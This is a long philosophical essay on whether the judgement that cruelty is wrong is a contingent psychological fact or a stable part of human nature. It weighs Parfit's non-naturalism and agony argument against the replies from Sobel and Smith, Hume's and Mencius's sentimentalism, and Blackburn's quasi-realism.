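# Is the Judgement That Cruelty Is Wrong a Contingent Fact of Psychology or a Stable Part of Human Nature?

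## What the question asks

Most people judge that cruelty is wrong, and philosophers have disagreed for about three centuries over what that judgement rests on. Suppose a man ties a dog to a fence and jabs it with a stick because he enjoys hearing it yelp. A woman walking past sees him, feels sick, and thinks that what he is doing is wrong.

In the eighteenth century Francis Hutcheson, David Hume and Adam Smith held that verdicts like hers come from sentiment, because human nature makes people disapprove when they see such an act. Immanuel Kant objected that this made moral obligations conditional on people's interests and so limited their authority, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011). The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) made a related complaint. He believed that if morality was not objective, all human lives were meaningless,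 according to *Up Mount Improbable* (2023), the Dublin Review of Books' review of David Edmonds's biography of him. Philosophers who follow Hume, including Simon Blackburn of Cambridge, answer that sentiment is a sufficient foundation for morality.

The question is worded as a choice between two views of the judgement that cruelty is wrong, as a contingent fact of psychology or as a stable part of human nature. Whether we have to choose between them depends on what "judgement", "cruelty" and "contingent" mean, and all three words are hard to define.

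### The act, the distress and the verdict

The man's act would have happened even if nobody had walked past. The woman's distress is a feeling that will fade by the evening, but her judgement is a thought about the act, and she could still defend that judgement a year later.

Distress at suffering and the judgement that an act is wrong are easily confused because they usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. A veterinary student making a first incision in a live dog may feel sick and badly want to stop, while judging the operation right. This felt reluctance to cause suffering is an aversion to harming. Someone reading about torture in a distant prison may feel almost nothing and still judge it wrong without hesitation. That verdict is a moral judgement. A moral sentiment is a feeling of approval or disapproval towards an act or a character, such as the woman's indignation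 at the man with the stick. Her indignation is directed at him, whereas distress alone might only make her look away and hurry home.

The distinction between being averse to cruelty and judging it wrong affects how to read the evidence. If people's hands shake when an experimenter asks them to hurt someone, that is good evidence of aversion but fairly weak evidence about what they think is wrong. A survey of moral opinions is better evidence of those judgements but weaker evidence of aversion.

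A further question is what the verdict is about. *Must we Weep for Sentimentalism?* (Blackburn, 2006) calls a verdict of this kind "dog-dependent". Someone explaining why it is wrong to kick dogs for fun will point to the dog and its pain, not to her own feelings. Blackburn contrasts this with etiquette. In a community where returning a gift is an insult, it really would be wrong to return one, but only because of how people there feel about it. He denies that cruelty works like this. If a whole society admired harsh and negligent parents, he would think its treatment of children no better, and its admiration would make the picture worse. So a philosopher can agree with Hume about where moral verdicts come from and still hold that the woman at the fence is talking about the dog.

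### What counts as cruelty

Definitions of cruelty agree on the man with the stick but differ on less clear cases. In a 2006 article, Victor Nell defined cruelty as the deliberate infliction of pain on living creatures, "sometimes indifferently, but often with delight". The Oxford English Dictionary also allows for both. *Cruelty, Sadism, and the Joy of Inflicting Pain for Its Own Sake* (2022) requires delight, and equates cruelty with what psychologists call everyday sadism. Mayes, in *Naturalizing Cruelty*, also excludes indifference. He proposes a definition for scientific use, "a creature's disposition to be rewarded by the perception of injury", which leaves open whether a cat playing with a mouse is cruel.

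The narrower definitions suit the study of sadism, but they leave out much of what people condemn as cruel. People would call a jailer cruel for letting prisoners freeze because he couldn't be bothered to fetch blankets, even if he took no pleasure in their suffering. The wider definition is more useful for a dispute about a moral judgement. It defines cruelty as knowingly causing suffering, either for its own sake or with indifference to the victim, without a justification that the person judging accepts.

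Surgery is the easiest test of what counts as cruelty. Before anaesthetics, a surgeon knowingly caused agony, but this was not cruel, because he did it to save the patient and would have used a painless method if there had been one. It would be cruel for a surgeon today to leave out the anaesthetic to save ten minutes.

Harsh punishment is a harder case, because the pain is part of the purpose. Suppose a magistrate orders a thief flogged. An onlooker who thinks the thief deserves it, or that it will deter other thieves, calls the sentence severe, while one who rejects both reasons calls it cruel. The two may agree entirely about the man with the stick but differ over desert and deterrence. A historian could not tell from the number of floggings alone which attitude was common.

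"Causing" has to cover omissions, because neglect can be cruel. We blame an owner who lets a dog starve in a shed for failing to feed it. Animal hoarders are a harder case. Harold Herzog and Arnold Arluke, commenting on Nell, objected that a definition based on intent plays down the harm hoarders do, since hoarders often have no clear intent to hurt anything. Under the wider definition, a hoarder is cruel if she sees that her cats are sick and does not care, but not if she sincerely fails to notice. Some people will find this too lenient, since the cats suffer just as much either way.

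People may agree on the facts about slaughter for food and still disagree about whether it is cruel. The slaughterman knows that the animals may suffer, but he does not kill them to make them suffer. Most meat eaters accept food as a justification, at least if the killing is quick. Many vegetarians do not, and some of them call the whole practice cruel.

Seth, a character Mayes invented, is a test case for the word "knowingly". He loves hurting people, but he enjoys it most when he avoids thinking about what his victims feel. When his mother makes him think about it, he feels bad. Nell's definition excludes him because his aim is not the suffering itself. Mayes expects most readers to call him cruel anyway. The wider definition also counts him as cruel, because he knows well enough what he is doing and prefers not to think about it.

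The clause about justification has a drawback. Mayes suspects that people's abhorrence of cruelty leads them to define it so that it is almost always wrong. *Cruelty, Sadism, and the Joy of Inflicting Pain for Its Own Sake* likewise holds that calling someone cruel does not depend on judging the act wrong. If "cruelty" simply meant "wrongful infliction of suffering", then "cruelty is wrong" would be true by definition, and finding that every society condemns cruelty would only tell us about the word. In any case, as Finlay (2012) notes in *Metaethics*, "cruel" is one of the words that philosophers call "thick", along with "brave" and "honest", because they describe and evaluate at once.

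The judgement still has some content of its own. A person could hold that tormenting a dog has no justification and needs none, because a dog's pain counts for nothing. Someone who judges that cruelty is wrong denies this and holds that the victim's suffering calls for a justification. Researchers can also avoid the loaded word "cruelty" by describing the man, the stick and the dog, and asking people whether he is doing anything wrong. Claims that the judgement is universal need testing in that way, by looking at what people excuse and whose suffering they count.

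### Four senses of "contingent"

In the strict philosophical sense, a contingent truth is one that could have been otherwise. People also call an attitude contingent when they mean that it has a causal history, varies between people or societies, or is easily changed. People often switch between these meanings when they argue about morality, and the most damaging switch is from "could have been otherwise" to "easily changed".

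The liking for sweet things shows why that step fails. Humans might have lacked it, like cats, which cannot taste sugar. It also has a causal history, presumably involving ancestors who benefited from finding ripe fruit. Yet it appears in infants everywhere, and hardly anyone has been argued out of it. The fashionable width of trouser legs could also have been different, but unlike the liking for sweet things, it changes every few years.

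Whether a trait varies between people is also a different question from whether it can change. The language a child grows up speaking depends entirely on the people around her, and few human traits differ more from place to place, but no argument will make her stop understanding it at forty. By contrast, nearly everyone believed for most of recorded history that the sun went round the earth, and most people abandoned that belief after astronomers showed it was false.

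Unlike all of these, the fact that 7 + 5 = 12 is not contingent in any of the four senses. But a child's *belief* that 7 + 5 = 12 has causes, probably including a teacher. So showing that a belief has causes does not show that the thing believed could have been otherwise. Likewise, showing that evolution or upbringing produced the judgement that cruelty is wrong does not by itself tell us anything about the wrongness of cruelty.

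Is the judgement more like the belief about the sum or the taste for sugar? In Blackburn's *An Ethical Dialogue* (2023), a short piece for general readers, a character who believes in independent moral facts says that people know moral truth by reason, as they know mathematical truth. Another character replies that nobody can make sense of a person who insists that 7 + 5 is 13, but a swindler who empties other people's bank accounts is easy to understand. The swindler's fault is in what he cares about, and his reasoning may be excellent. This is a fair point about how people go wrong, but it does not settle the matter, because someone who believes in moral facts can say that the swindler sees the truth and ignores it.

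Once these senses are separated, the two answers in the original question are compatible, because "contingent" is strictly the opposite of "necessary", not of "stable". A stable attitude develops in most people across varied conditions and is hard to remove, while a fragile one gives way easily to argument, circumstance or upbringing. The judgement that cruelty is wrong could be both contingent and stable, like the sweet tooth. Whether it would then also count as part of human nature depends on what makes a trait part of human nature, which is a separate dispute. The judgement could also be stable in one respect and fragile in another. For example, people everywhere might condemn gratuitous torment, while the range of creatures this condemnation covers changes from century to century.

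### Three views of what the judgement is

Non-naturalists hold that there are truths about reasons and value that are not facts about nature or psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* describes the position, very roughly, as the idea that moral philosophy is autonomous from the natural sciences. Parfit's version is unusual. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Non-Metaphysical Cognitivism* (2010), he says that such truths are true in the strongest sense but "have no ontological implications", meaning that they don't require any special properties to exist, either in space and time or beyond them. He compared them to truths about numbers. On this view, the man at the fence would be doing wrong even if every human being enjoyed the show. According to Skorupski's 2018 review in the journal *Mind*, Parfit thought that without irreducible reasons nothing matters.

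Expressivists think that moral sentences conventionally express attitudes for or against something, as opposed to beliefs (van Roojen, 2015, *Expressivism*). Someone who says "that's wrong" is opposing the act and pressing others to oppose it too. Most expressivists today are also quasi-realists, who try to vindicate ordinary moral talk, including talk of truth and error, without adding moral facts to the world. The quasi-realist in Blackburn's dialogue is happy to say that the perpetrators of the Holocaust were *really* evil, and explains that he uses "really" to insist that horror is the right reaction.

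Humean constructivists hold that what a person has reason to do follows from that person's own evaluative attitudes. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes the definition given by Sharon Street, the best-known defender of the view: a consideration is a reason for someone to act if the judgement that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of" that person's other judgements about reasons. Those judgements start from values that each person happens to have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Humean constructivists therefore accept that a perfectly coherent Caligula who valued suffering above everything would have reason to torture people for fun. This is a deeper contingency than an expressivist like Blackburn accepts, since he grants only that people might not have disapproved of cruelty and still condemns the torturer,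 while Street grants that the torturer might have no reason to stop.

### Two separate questions

The question is how robust the judgement against cruelty is. This is a factual matter, and evolutionary theory, experiments, anthropology and history all bear on it. It includes whether the judgement develops in children who grow up in very different conditions, whether people who feel little empathy still reach it, and what happens to it when people are under orders or at war. Cruelty could be common even if the judgement is robust. Nell argued that cruelty is a by-product of predation and that manifestly normal people commit it without any training. If he is right, any stable condemnation of cruelty must coexist with a stable appetite for it.

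No experiment can settle whether a robust judgement that cruelty is wrong would be enough to show that cruelty matters. Suppose everyone everywhere condemned the man with the stick and nothing could change their minds. Parfit would say that this was one more fact about human psychology. It would not show that cruelty matters in what he called the reason-implying sense, in which something matters if everyone has reason to care about it, whether or not they do. Blackburn, replying to Parfit in *All Souls Night*, takes the example of his own children. Whether they are flourishing is a question about them, and how much it matters to him is a fact about his values and concerns. Blackburn thinks this description is complete, while Parfit thinks it omits the only kind of mattering worth having.

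Suppose the evidence showed that people's condemnation of cruelty changes easily. Parfit could say that the truth about cruelty was unaffected, just as arithmetic would stay the same if schools stopped teaching it, though he would have to explain how such unreliable judges came to know that truth. Blackburn would still condemn the man, along with everyone who had stopped minding cruelty. The evidence matters most to Street's view. She holds that people have a reason to object to cruelty only if their values give them grounds to, so the number of people with a reason to untie the dog depends on how widespread and durable such values are.

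## Parfit's argument that facts about our attitudes cannot make cruelty matter

### Hare's Swiss guest

Parfit's *Normativity* (2006), an essay on what it is to have a reason, opens with a story from R. M. Hare, another Oxford philosopher. A young Swiss guest of Hare's read a book by Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare asked him what the word "matters" does, and the guest soon agreed that people who say something matters are expressing their concern about it. Concern is always somebody's, Hare continued, so when someone says that nothing matters, we can ask whose concern he is talking about. The guest could not sincerely mean his own, because he was concerned about several things.

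Hare thought his guest had mistaken mattering for an activity that a close observer might see things doing. Since nobody ever sees this, a novelist can easily persuade us that nothing matters.

Parfit replied that Hare does not understand one use of "matters". Someone who fears that nothing matters may know that he cares about his friends and his breakfast. He fears that none of it is worth caring about, and listing his concerns would not remove that fear. Parfit noticed that Hare never reminded the young man that some things, such as suffering, do matter. He attributed this to Hare's theory, which holds that people care about things but that nothing can truly be described as mattering.

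The same disagreement arises over the man who jabs a tied-up dog for fun. If the woman walking past says that the dog's pain matters, Hare would say she is expressing her concern for the dog. Parfit would allow that she may instead mean that the man has a reason to care about the dog's pain even though he doesn't.

Parfit did not set out an argument about cruelty in one place, but his texts supply the steps:

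1. Cruelty matters, in the reason-implying sense, only if everyone has reason to care about the suffering it causes, whether or not they do care.
2. Facts about attitudes are facts about what people care about, or would care about if they thought harder.
3. No fact of that kind can by itself give everyone a reason to care.
4. So facts about attitudes cannot make cruelty matter.
5. So if there are no further truths about reasons, cruelty does not matter, and neither does anything else.

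Hare would reject the argument from the start, because he thought the reason-implying sense was meaningless. He asked his readers to imagine one world with values built into its fabric and another in which those values have been annihilated, while the people in both go on caring about the same things. He said there was no difference between the two worlds.

Parfit replied to Hare with an analogy from arithmetic. Suppose an empiricist thinks that 5 + 3 = 8 only because people who add 3 to 5 nearly always get 8. He might ask us how our world differs from one in which sums are not necessary truths but mathematicians reach all the same answers. We could find no difference, but only because the world he describes is inconceivable. Parfit thought that one of Hare's worlds is inconceivable too, because intense suffering is bad either in every possible world or, if badness is not something that suffering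 could have, in none.

This is a good reply, but it shows only that Hare had not proved talk of objective value meaningless. Parfit left open which of the two worlds is the impossible one, and said that he would not try in that essay to defend the existence of normative truths (truths about what we ought to do, or have reason to do or care about). He also thought that we can define a reason only in terms of other normative ideas, such as "ought", just as we can explain time only in temporal terms. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian critic, called people with this view dogmatic rationalists and observed that they have so little positive to say that they mostly attack their opponents. Parfit agreed that this described what he was about to do, and said he had no alternative.

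### A husband who will not change

Parfit's case for the third step, that facts about what people care about cannot give everyone a reason to care, begins with an example of cruelty from Bernard Williams. Williams thought that a person's reasons must have some connection with what could motivate him. He imagined a man who maltreats his wife and whose behaviour no amount of informed and rational deliberation would change. Williams thought that the wife's unhappiness does not give this man a reason to treat her better. We can say that it would be better if the man behaved differently, but Williams could not see what we would add by saying that he has a reason to.

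Parfit said that we would be adding that he has a reason to stop. Williams also asked what leverage such reasons could have on a fanatical Nazi. Parfit answered that the wrongness of what the Nazis did had no leverage on them either, but they still acted wrongly. When we say that someone has a reason to stop, we are trying to say something true about him, even if we have no hope of influencing him. Parfit held that we should care even if we don't.

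Parfit thought that a surprising number of philosophers, including Korsgaard and the young Thomas Nagel, had confused normative force, which concerns what we should do, with motivating force, which concerns what moves us. Anyone who makes this mistake will think that if a consideration cannot move the husband, it gives him no reason to act.

Williams could fairly answer that Parfit has only repeated the disputed claim. We now know that Parfit meant something more by "he has a reason" than Williams did, but not that anyone has reasons in Parfit's sense. To show that people do, Parfit needed a case in which hardly anyone can deny that a person has a reason, although none of her desires supplies it. He found it in a person's attitude to her own future pain.

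### The agony argument

Parfit (2011), in *On What Matters*, attacked what he called subjective theories, which say that our reasons all come from our desires and aims. He gave several arguments, but the only one he called decisive was the agony argument, according to Sobel, in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (2011). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Subjective theories say that all of a person's reasons depend on the desires and aims she has now, or would have now after ideal deliberation, meaning clear thought with the relevant facts in view.
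2. A person could know that some event will cause her agony and, even after ideal deliberation, have no desire to avoid it.
3. Subjective theories therefore imply that she has no reason to want to avoid this agony and, if avoiding it would serve none of her other aims, no reason to try.
4. But everyone has a reason to want to avoid, and to try to avoid, all future agony.
5. So subjective theories are false.

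Someone might object that a state isn't agony unless the person in it desperately wants it to end. Parfit agreed about present agony, but said that we can know we will want to escape a pain next month and still not care about it today. His earlier book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has a purer case, which Chappell retells in *Parfit's Ethics*. A man doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose a painful operation on a Tuesday over a much less painful one on the Wednesday, knowing that he will regret it. He has made no mistake about the facts or about how to get what he wants, but most of us would call his preference crazy.

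Sobel explains why Parfit chose agony rather than morality as his example. Many subjectivists will calmly accept that a person who doesn't care about others has no reason to be moral, but it is much harder to say that someone has no reason to avoid agony.

Parfit's agony argument concerns one's own future pain, but cruelty concerns somebody else's, so he needs a further argument. He had given one in 1984, against the view that only one's own interests count. Suppose that I must care about my pain next year because of how pain feels, and being later doesn't make it hurt less. Being someone else's pain doesn't make it hurt less either. So if agony gives me a reason because of what it is like, a dog's agony would seem to give me one too. An opponent could still say that pain gives reasons only to whoever will feel it, and the agony argument by itself does not refute this. Parfit went further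 than most people would in giving weight to others' suffering. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he thought that nobody could ever deserve to suffer, so a magistrate who has a thief flogged could not justify it by saying the thief deserved it.

### What Sobel and Smith deny

Sobel accepts that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, but denies that subjectivists must say otherwise. He proposes the Reasons Transfer Principle, which says that if a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help bring it about. When the agony comes, she will want it to stop, and that desire will give her a reason to escape it. By the principle, she therefore has a reason now to help prevent the agony, even if she does not care about it at present.

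Parfit said that subjectivists of the kind he was discussing could not appeal to future desires. Sobel replies that Parfit merely stipulated this. If a theory with the transfer principle shouldn't be called "subjectivism", Sobel would give up the name, because every reason would still come ultimately from concerns that people have no reason to have.

Chappell has two answers. The principle might give the woman a reason to act, but subjectivists still seem unable to say that she has a reason to *want* to avoid agony. The principle also treats all desires alike, so an equally strong desire to undergo agony, or to count blades of grass, would generate reasons too. It is debatable how much this should worry a subjectivist, since it will seem absurd mainly to people who already think some things are not worth wanting.

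Whichever of them is right, Sobel's subjectivist can use the transfer principle to tell the man with the stick that he has a reason to look after his own future, but not that he has a reason to stop beating the dog. Sobel holds that reasons transfer between the earlier and later stages of one person because they are the same person, and that this is why they do not transfer from one person to another.

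Sobel's other objection is stronger. He quotes Parfit's claim that any chain of desire-based reasons must begin with a desire we have no reason to have, that such desires cannot give us reasons, and that subjective theories are therefore "built on sand". But Parfit also believed that a sensation is painful only because the person feeling it dislikes it, and that we have no reason to dislike the sensations we do. Yet he thought this dislike gives us a reason to avoid pain. So he cannot consistently hold that only attitudes we have reason to have can give us reasons.

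Parfit defended his view by arguing that disliking a sensation is not a desire, because we can dislike only what we are feeling now and a dislike cannot be fulfilled. Sobel points out that this distinguishes dislikes from some desires but perhaps not all, and doesn't explain why dislikes should give reasons when desires can't. I think Sobel is right, and this shows that Parfit's conclusion needs careful wording. On Parfit's own view, cruelty to the dog matters partly because of an attitude, the dog's dislike of what it is feeling, but he denies that it could matter because of the attitudes of the man, the passer-by or their society.

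Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, rejects a different premise, that a person could deliberate ideally and still have no desire to avoid agony. In his view, a fully rational person has the capacities to form beliefs for good reasons and to get what she wants, and exercises both without conflict. They can easily conflict, as in wishful thinking. Smith argues that to keep them in harmony she must, whatever else she wants, want not to interfere with anyone's use of these capacities, including her own, now or later, and want to help ensure that everyone has them. Because agony wrecks both capacities, any fully rational person would want to avoid it, so subjectivists can say that we all have a reason to avoid it.

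Parfit replied that subjectivists may appeal only to procedural rationality, which concerns how we deliberate, and that we can be procedurally rational whatever we care about. Smith answers that Parfit has confused what a subjectivist assumes with what she can prove. In Smith's view, the subjectivist starts from coherence, a purely structural idea, and derives the desire to avoid agony from it.

If the derivation works, it gives Smith more than Sobel has, because the required desires concern other people too, so a torturer would fail by the standard of his own rationality. But much depends on whether coherence really requires a desire to protect *other people's* thinking, and Smith only sketches that part of the argument. The derivation also gives an odd account of what is wrong with agony, which is to be avoided because it stops people thinking and acting, rather than for the obvious reason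 that it hurts. It is also unclear how much a principle about forming beliefs for good reasons would protect a dog.

### Why other theories seemed close to nihilism

Parfit thought that naturalism and expressivism were close to nihilism, the view that nothing matters. He wrote in *On What Matters*, "Normativity is either an illusion, or involves irreducibly normative facts."

Naturalists think facts about right and wrong are facts of the kind that science can study. A naturalist might say that an act's being wrong is the same fact as its lowering the general welfare. Parfit agreed with naturalists that there are truths about what we ought to do, but thought they had confused these truths with the natural facts the truths are about. It is a natural fact that jabbing the dog causes pain. Parfit thought it was a further fact that this pain is a reason to stop, and that a complete natural description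 of the scene would leave this further fact out.

Non-cognitivists, the best known of whom are expressivists, see that no natural fact could make cruelty matter, but they appeal to attitudes instead. Parfit thought the passer-by's condemnation could be normative only if it could be true in a strong sense, and did not just express what she is against.

Parfit (2017) argued in *Responses* that if the normative truths he believed in did not exist, we would have no reason to care about anything, and so nothing would matter. Pain would hurt just as much, and people would still mind it and punish those who inflict it, but in his view they would have no reason to do so. He wrote that in that case he and two earlier moral philosophers he admired, Henry Sidgwick and W. D. Ross, "would have wasted much of our lives".

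In *What Matters about Meta-ethics?*, Schroeder argues that Parfit would not have wasted his life even if there were no irreducible normative truths. Parfit wrote *Reasons and Persons*, one of the century's great contributions to moral thinking, and moral thinking is among the things that matter most. This argument doesn't rely on irreducible truths. Some theories would undermine it, such as the view that nothing matters or that progress in ethics is impossible, but Schroeder's own theory would not. He thinks that mattering can be analysed in non-normative terms, but he is more certain that some things matter than he is of any analysis, and he would give up the analysis if the two conflicted.

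A naturalist like Schroeder can treat cruelty the same way, starting from the conviction that the dog's pain matters and then asking what its mattering consists in. Parfit has to show that every such account fails, which is harder than showing that some do. But Schroeder can't be more confident that one will succeed than Parfit can be that they all fail.

By 2017 Parfit had become more conciliatory. In his reply to the naturalist David Copp, he said that only some naturalists were close to nihilism and was glad to learn that Copp was not among them. Copp compares wrongness with water. "Water is water" and "water is H2O" state the same fact about the world, but they are different propositions, and only the second was a discovery. Similarly, he thinks, a true claim that an act is wrong need not state any extra fact about the world, but it does state a distinct, non-natural proposition. This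 satisfied Parfit, who announced in the third volume of *On What Matters* that he had also settled his main disagreements with the naturalist Peter Railton and the expressivist Allan Gibbard. If that is right, the charge of near-nihilism cannot apply to everyone who starts from attitudes.

### Necessary truths and contingent attitudes

Parfit compared moral truths with mathematical ones to make irreducible moral truths less mysterious, since he thought that neither kind implies anything about what exists. He spoke of the property of being wrong only because any claim about a thing can be reworded as a claim about its properties. For example, saying that a proof has the property of being valid adds nothing to saying that it is valid.

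*On What Matters, Volume III*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that this rewording cannot make a claim lightweight. "Is a black hole" and "has the property of being a black hole" are also equivalent, and using either makes a substantial claim about the universe. Whether calling something wrong does so depends on what "wrong" means. Philosophers of mathematics also disagree about whether arithmetic can be true if there are no numbers, so the comparison with mathematics relies on an unsettled question.

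The comparison shows that Parfit thought our attitudes were contingent but fundamental truths about value, if there are any, were not. On his view, there could not be a world in which intense suffering was just the same but wasn't bad. Our attitudes are contingent in the strict sense, since a person can fail to care about her own future agony or a dog's. In retelling Hare's story, Parfit also mentioned that people's values differ and may change, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

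Parfit's phrase "built on sand" means that nothing justifies the desires from which the others derive, not that desires are flimsy. The objection would apply equally to a desire that nobody could ever shake. Parfit made this point against W. D. Falk, who thought that a person ought to do whatever she would be irresistibly moved to do after reviewing the facts. Parfit imagined finding himself, after reflection, irresistibly impelled to eat light bulbs. On Falk's view, he would then be rationally obliged to eat them. Parfit also imagined an SS officer whose oath to Hitler makes him incapable of disobeying an order to slaughter civilians. The officer's loyalty could hardly be more stable, but the slaughter is still very wrong.

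Parfit's argument needs the claim that the attitudes of those who judge cruelty are the wrong kind of thing to make it matter, however stable those attitudes are. The agony argument needs only that someone could lack the desire to avoid agony, and Sobel concedes that a theory of reasons must cover other possible agents as well as human beings. Proof that every human being hates cruelty, and always will, would therefore affect neither argument. Proof that every rational being must hate it would be different, because Smith's subjectivist could then agree with Parfit about who has reason to avoid or prevent agony. They would differ only over whether agony matters because rational beings would want to avoid it, or whether rational beings would want to avoid it because it matters.

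### The Convergence Claim

Fragile attitudes would also trouble Parfit because he thought that if we disagree with people who are as likely as we are to be right, we should doubt our own view, and perhaps doubt that any of us could be right. People have agreed much less about morality than mathematicians have about arithmetic.

Parfit's answer, in the second volume of *On What Matters*, was a prediction he called the Convergence Claim. He claimed that we would nearly all have similar beliefs about what matters if we all knew the relevant non-moral facts, used the same normative concepts, understood the arguments and reflected on them carefully, and were free of distorting influences. He had ended *Reasons and Persons* with a similar hope, that we may yet reach agreement because non-religious ethics is still very young.

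For Parfit, such agreement would be evidence that people can recognise that cruelty matters, but it would not *make* cruelty matter, just as a consensus of mathematicians does not make a theorem true. This part of his view is the most vulnerable to findings about human psychology. If careful, well-informed people raised in different conditions still disagreed about whether gratuitous torment is wrong, he would have to doubt either that there is a truth about it or that we can know it. He devoted a chapter to Nietzsche, whose praise of suffering looked like a counterexample.

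The weak point of the Convergence Claim is the phrase "distorting influences". Self-interest and a cruel upbringing are obvious examples, but we call a cruel upbringing distorting partly because we already think cruelty is wrong. If Parfit counted everyone who approved of cruelty as distorted, agreement would be guaranteed and would be evidence of nothing. The claim is a real prediction only if someone could list the distortions before finding out who approves of what.

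## The reply from Hume's tradition

People traced moral judgement to feeling long before Hume. In the fourth century BC the Chinese philosopher Mencius asked his readers to imagine someone who suddenly sees a small child about to fall into a well. He said anyone would feel alarm and compassion, and not because they wanted to please the child's parents, win a good name among the neighbours, or avoid hearing the child's cries.

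Mencius thought that a person without this compassion would not be human, but he did not say that everyone would run to the well. He called compassion the sprout of benevolence, which needs tending. He compared human nature to Ox Mountain, where people had felled the trees and cattle had eaten the new shoots, so that visitors supposed nothing had ever grown there. He also reminded a king that he had once spared an ox on its way to ritual slaughter because he could not bear its frightened look, and had told his men to use a sheep instead. Mencius explained that the king had seen the ox but not the sheep. So he thought that everyone starts out with compassion, but that how far it extends depends on upbringing and on who is in sight.

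### Hume on malice and the dove

Hume gave feeling a larger role in moral judgement. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that anyone who examines a wilful murder by itself will find motives, passions and other facts, but never its viciousness. We find that only when we look within ourselves and notice a sentiment of disapproval towards the act.

His evidence that people share such sentiments comes mostly from *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), known as the second *Enquiry*. He asked whether a man out walking would tread as willingly on a stranger's gouty toes as on the pavement. Hume thought that perhaps no one had ever felt "absolute, unprovoked, disinterested malice". The adjectives narrow the claim a good deal, because someone who hurts an enemy in revenge was provoked, and a torturer who wants a confession is not disinterested.

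The man who jabs a tied-up dog for fun looks like a counterexample to Hume's claim. Hume could reply that the man wants amusement and so is not disinterested, but then hardly any cruelty would count against the claim.

Hume's theory needs much less than this. He asked readers to grant only that we have some benevolence, however small, "some particle of the dove", alongside elements of the wolf and the serpent. He even allowed that it might be too weak to move a hand or a finger. He thought it would still make us prefer what helps people to what harms them when we have nothing else at stake, and that moral distinctions start from this cool preference. If he is right, someone with only a faint aversion to harming others can still judge firmly that cruelty is wrong.

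Feelings vary with mood and distance, so Hume also had to explain how they produce steady verdicts. He said that a man who calls someone his enemy speaks only for himself, but that to call him vicious he must take a point of view he shares with other people. We discount our own interests much as we allow for distance when judging the size of a faraway ship.

In the same book, Hume imagined a species living among us, rational but too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He said "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, because he thought justice depends on mutual advantage. Blackburn discusses the passage in *Must we Weep for Sentimentalism?* and takes animals to be the nearest real case. He thinks sentiment can also give us duties of justice to such creatures, if we follow Adam Smith. For Smith, we sympathise with a victim's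 resentment as well as his pain, and when we can find no defence against that resentment, we feel we have wronged him, even if he cannot retaliate.

Towards the end of the *Treatise*, Hume argued that the moral sense gains strength when we reflect on its source. If we ask where our disapproval of cruelty comes from, we find sympathy, and we approve of sympathy. We do not approve of the sources of many other feelings. A man who learns that he dislikes a colleague's work only out of envy may be ashamed of the dislike and try to lose it.

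A judgement that survives reflection has a real kind of stability, but a community that admired hardness might reflect on the source of its own judgements, find hardness there, and approve of it too. Parfit would say that the two attitudes are still only attitudes, even if the people who hold them approve of them on reflection, and that neither gives anyone a reason to spare the dog. Blackburn gives the most developed answer to Parfit in Hume's tradition.

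### Betting on Eclipse

Blackburn's *All Souls Night*, a reply to *On What Matters*, starts with horse racing. We can work out how probable it is that a philosophy book weighs over two kilos by weighing a lot of philosophy books. But this afternoon's 2.30 race will happen only once, so it is hard to say what could make it true that a horse called Eclipse has an even chance of winning it. The probability theorist Richard von Mises concluded that single events do not have probabilities, but bookmakers went on offering odds on them.

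The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey found an explanation that allowed them to carry on. Someone who says that Eclipse has at least an even chance of winning is expressing a readiness to bet, for example to risk $1 for a chance of getting $2 back. This readiness is neither true nor false. But putting it into a sentence about Eclipse's chances gives people something to discuss, and one of them may know that Eclipse has flu.

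Blackburn imagines a bookmaker called Bill, who can offer 100 to 1 against horses like Eclipse and still make a good profit. His rival Kevin knows less and dares to offer only 10 to 1. Bill does not think he was wrong whenever an outsider wins, since unlikely things sometimes happen. But if he realises that he trusted a stable boy he should have doubted, he will say he was wrong about Eclipse's chances. Ramsey's theory lets him mean this without adding any special probability facts to the world.

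Blackburn thinks moral claims work in the same way. "Cruelty is wrong" expresses a settled opposition to cruelty, in a form that other people can accept, reject or argue with. He prefers to call this opposition a concern rather than a desire, because someone with a mere desire demands nothing of anybody else. If he likes sailing and his wife likes hill-walking, they have different desires but no disagreement. They can disagree once they have to plan a holiday together, and he thinks moral language exists for cases like this, where people have to decide together what to encourage and forbid.

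Parfit objected that Blackburn cannot explain what it would be for such an attitude to be mistaken. Blackburn had suggested that a mistaken attitude is one we would lose if we improved our standpoint. Parfit thought this was circular, because an improved standpoint would have to be one from which our attitudes were less likely to be mistaken.

In reply, Blackburn copies out Parfit's paragraph and puts "betting dispositions" where Parfit wrote about attitudes. The new version is unconvincing, since anyone can see that Bill is a better judge than Kevin because he listens to more gossip and studies the horses' form more carefully. Blackburn says we also know some of the ways a moral judge can improve, such as becoming better informed, more sympathetic, more imaginative or more coherent.

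He admits one large difference between the two cases. Bill and Kevin both want to win money, so the racecourse can test who is better at it. In ethics, people also disagree about what to aim for. A man who thinks that pity is a weakness will not agree that becoming more sympathetic would improve his judgement. Ramsey's theory shows that people can talk sensibly about mistakes without special facts for the mistakes to be about, but it does not provide a test that the man with the stick would have to accept.

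### If we approved of kicking dogs

Critics of Hume's tradition often object that if cruelty is wrong because we disapprove of it, then kicking dogs would be right if we all came to approve of it.

Blackburn takes this as a moral question about a world where people kick dogs and applaud each other for it. He judges that world by the standards he has now, since he has no others, and he condemns it, just as he condemned the society that admires harsh parents. The people he has imagined would disagree, but that only shows what they think. He says in *Must we Weep for Sentimentalism?* that the claim that the Iraq war was a good thing is not false in London and true in Texas.

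The philosopher Samuel Kerstein made a similar objection about obligation. He argued that if feelings are the basis of our obligations, a person without the feelings has no obligations, and so Blackburn must excuse anyone who lacks sympathy for a minority from the duty not to abuse it. Blackburn found this shocking. If we did not have certain feelings about parents and children, we would not condemn parents who neglect their children, but it does not follow that parents without those feelings are free to neglect them. The child's need obliges the parent, and people cannot escape an obligation by not caring about it, just as they cannot escape a debt that way.

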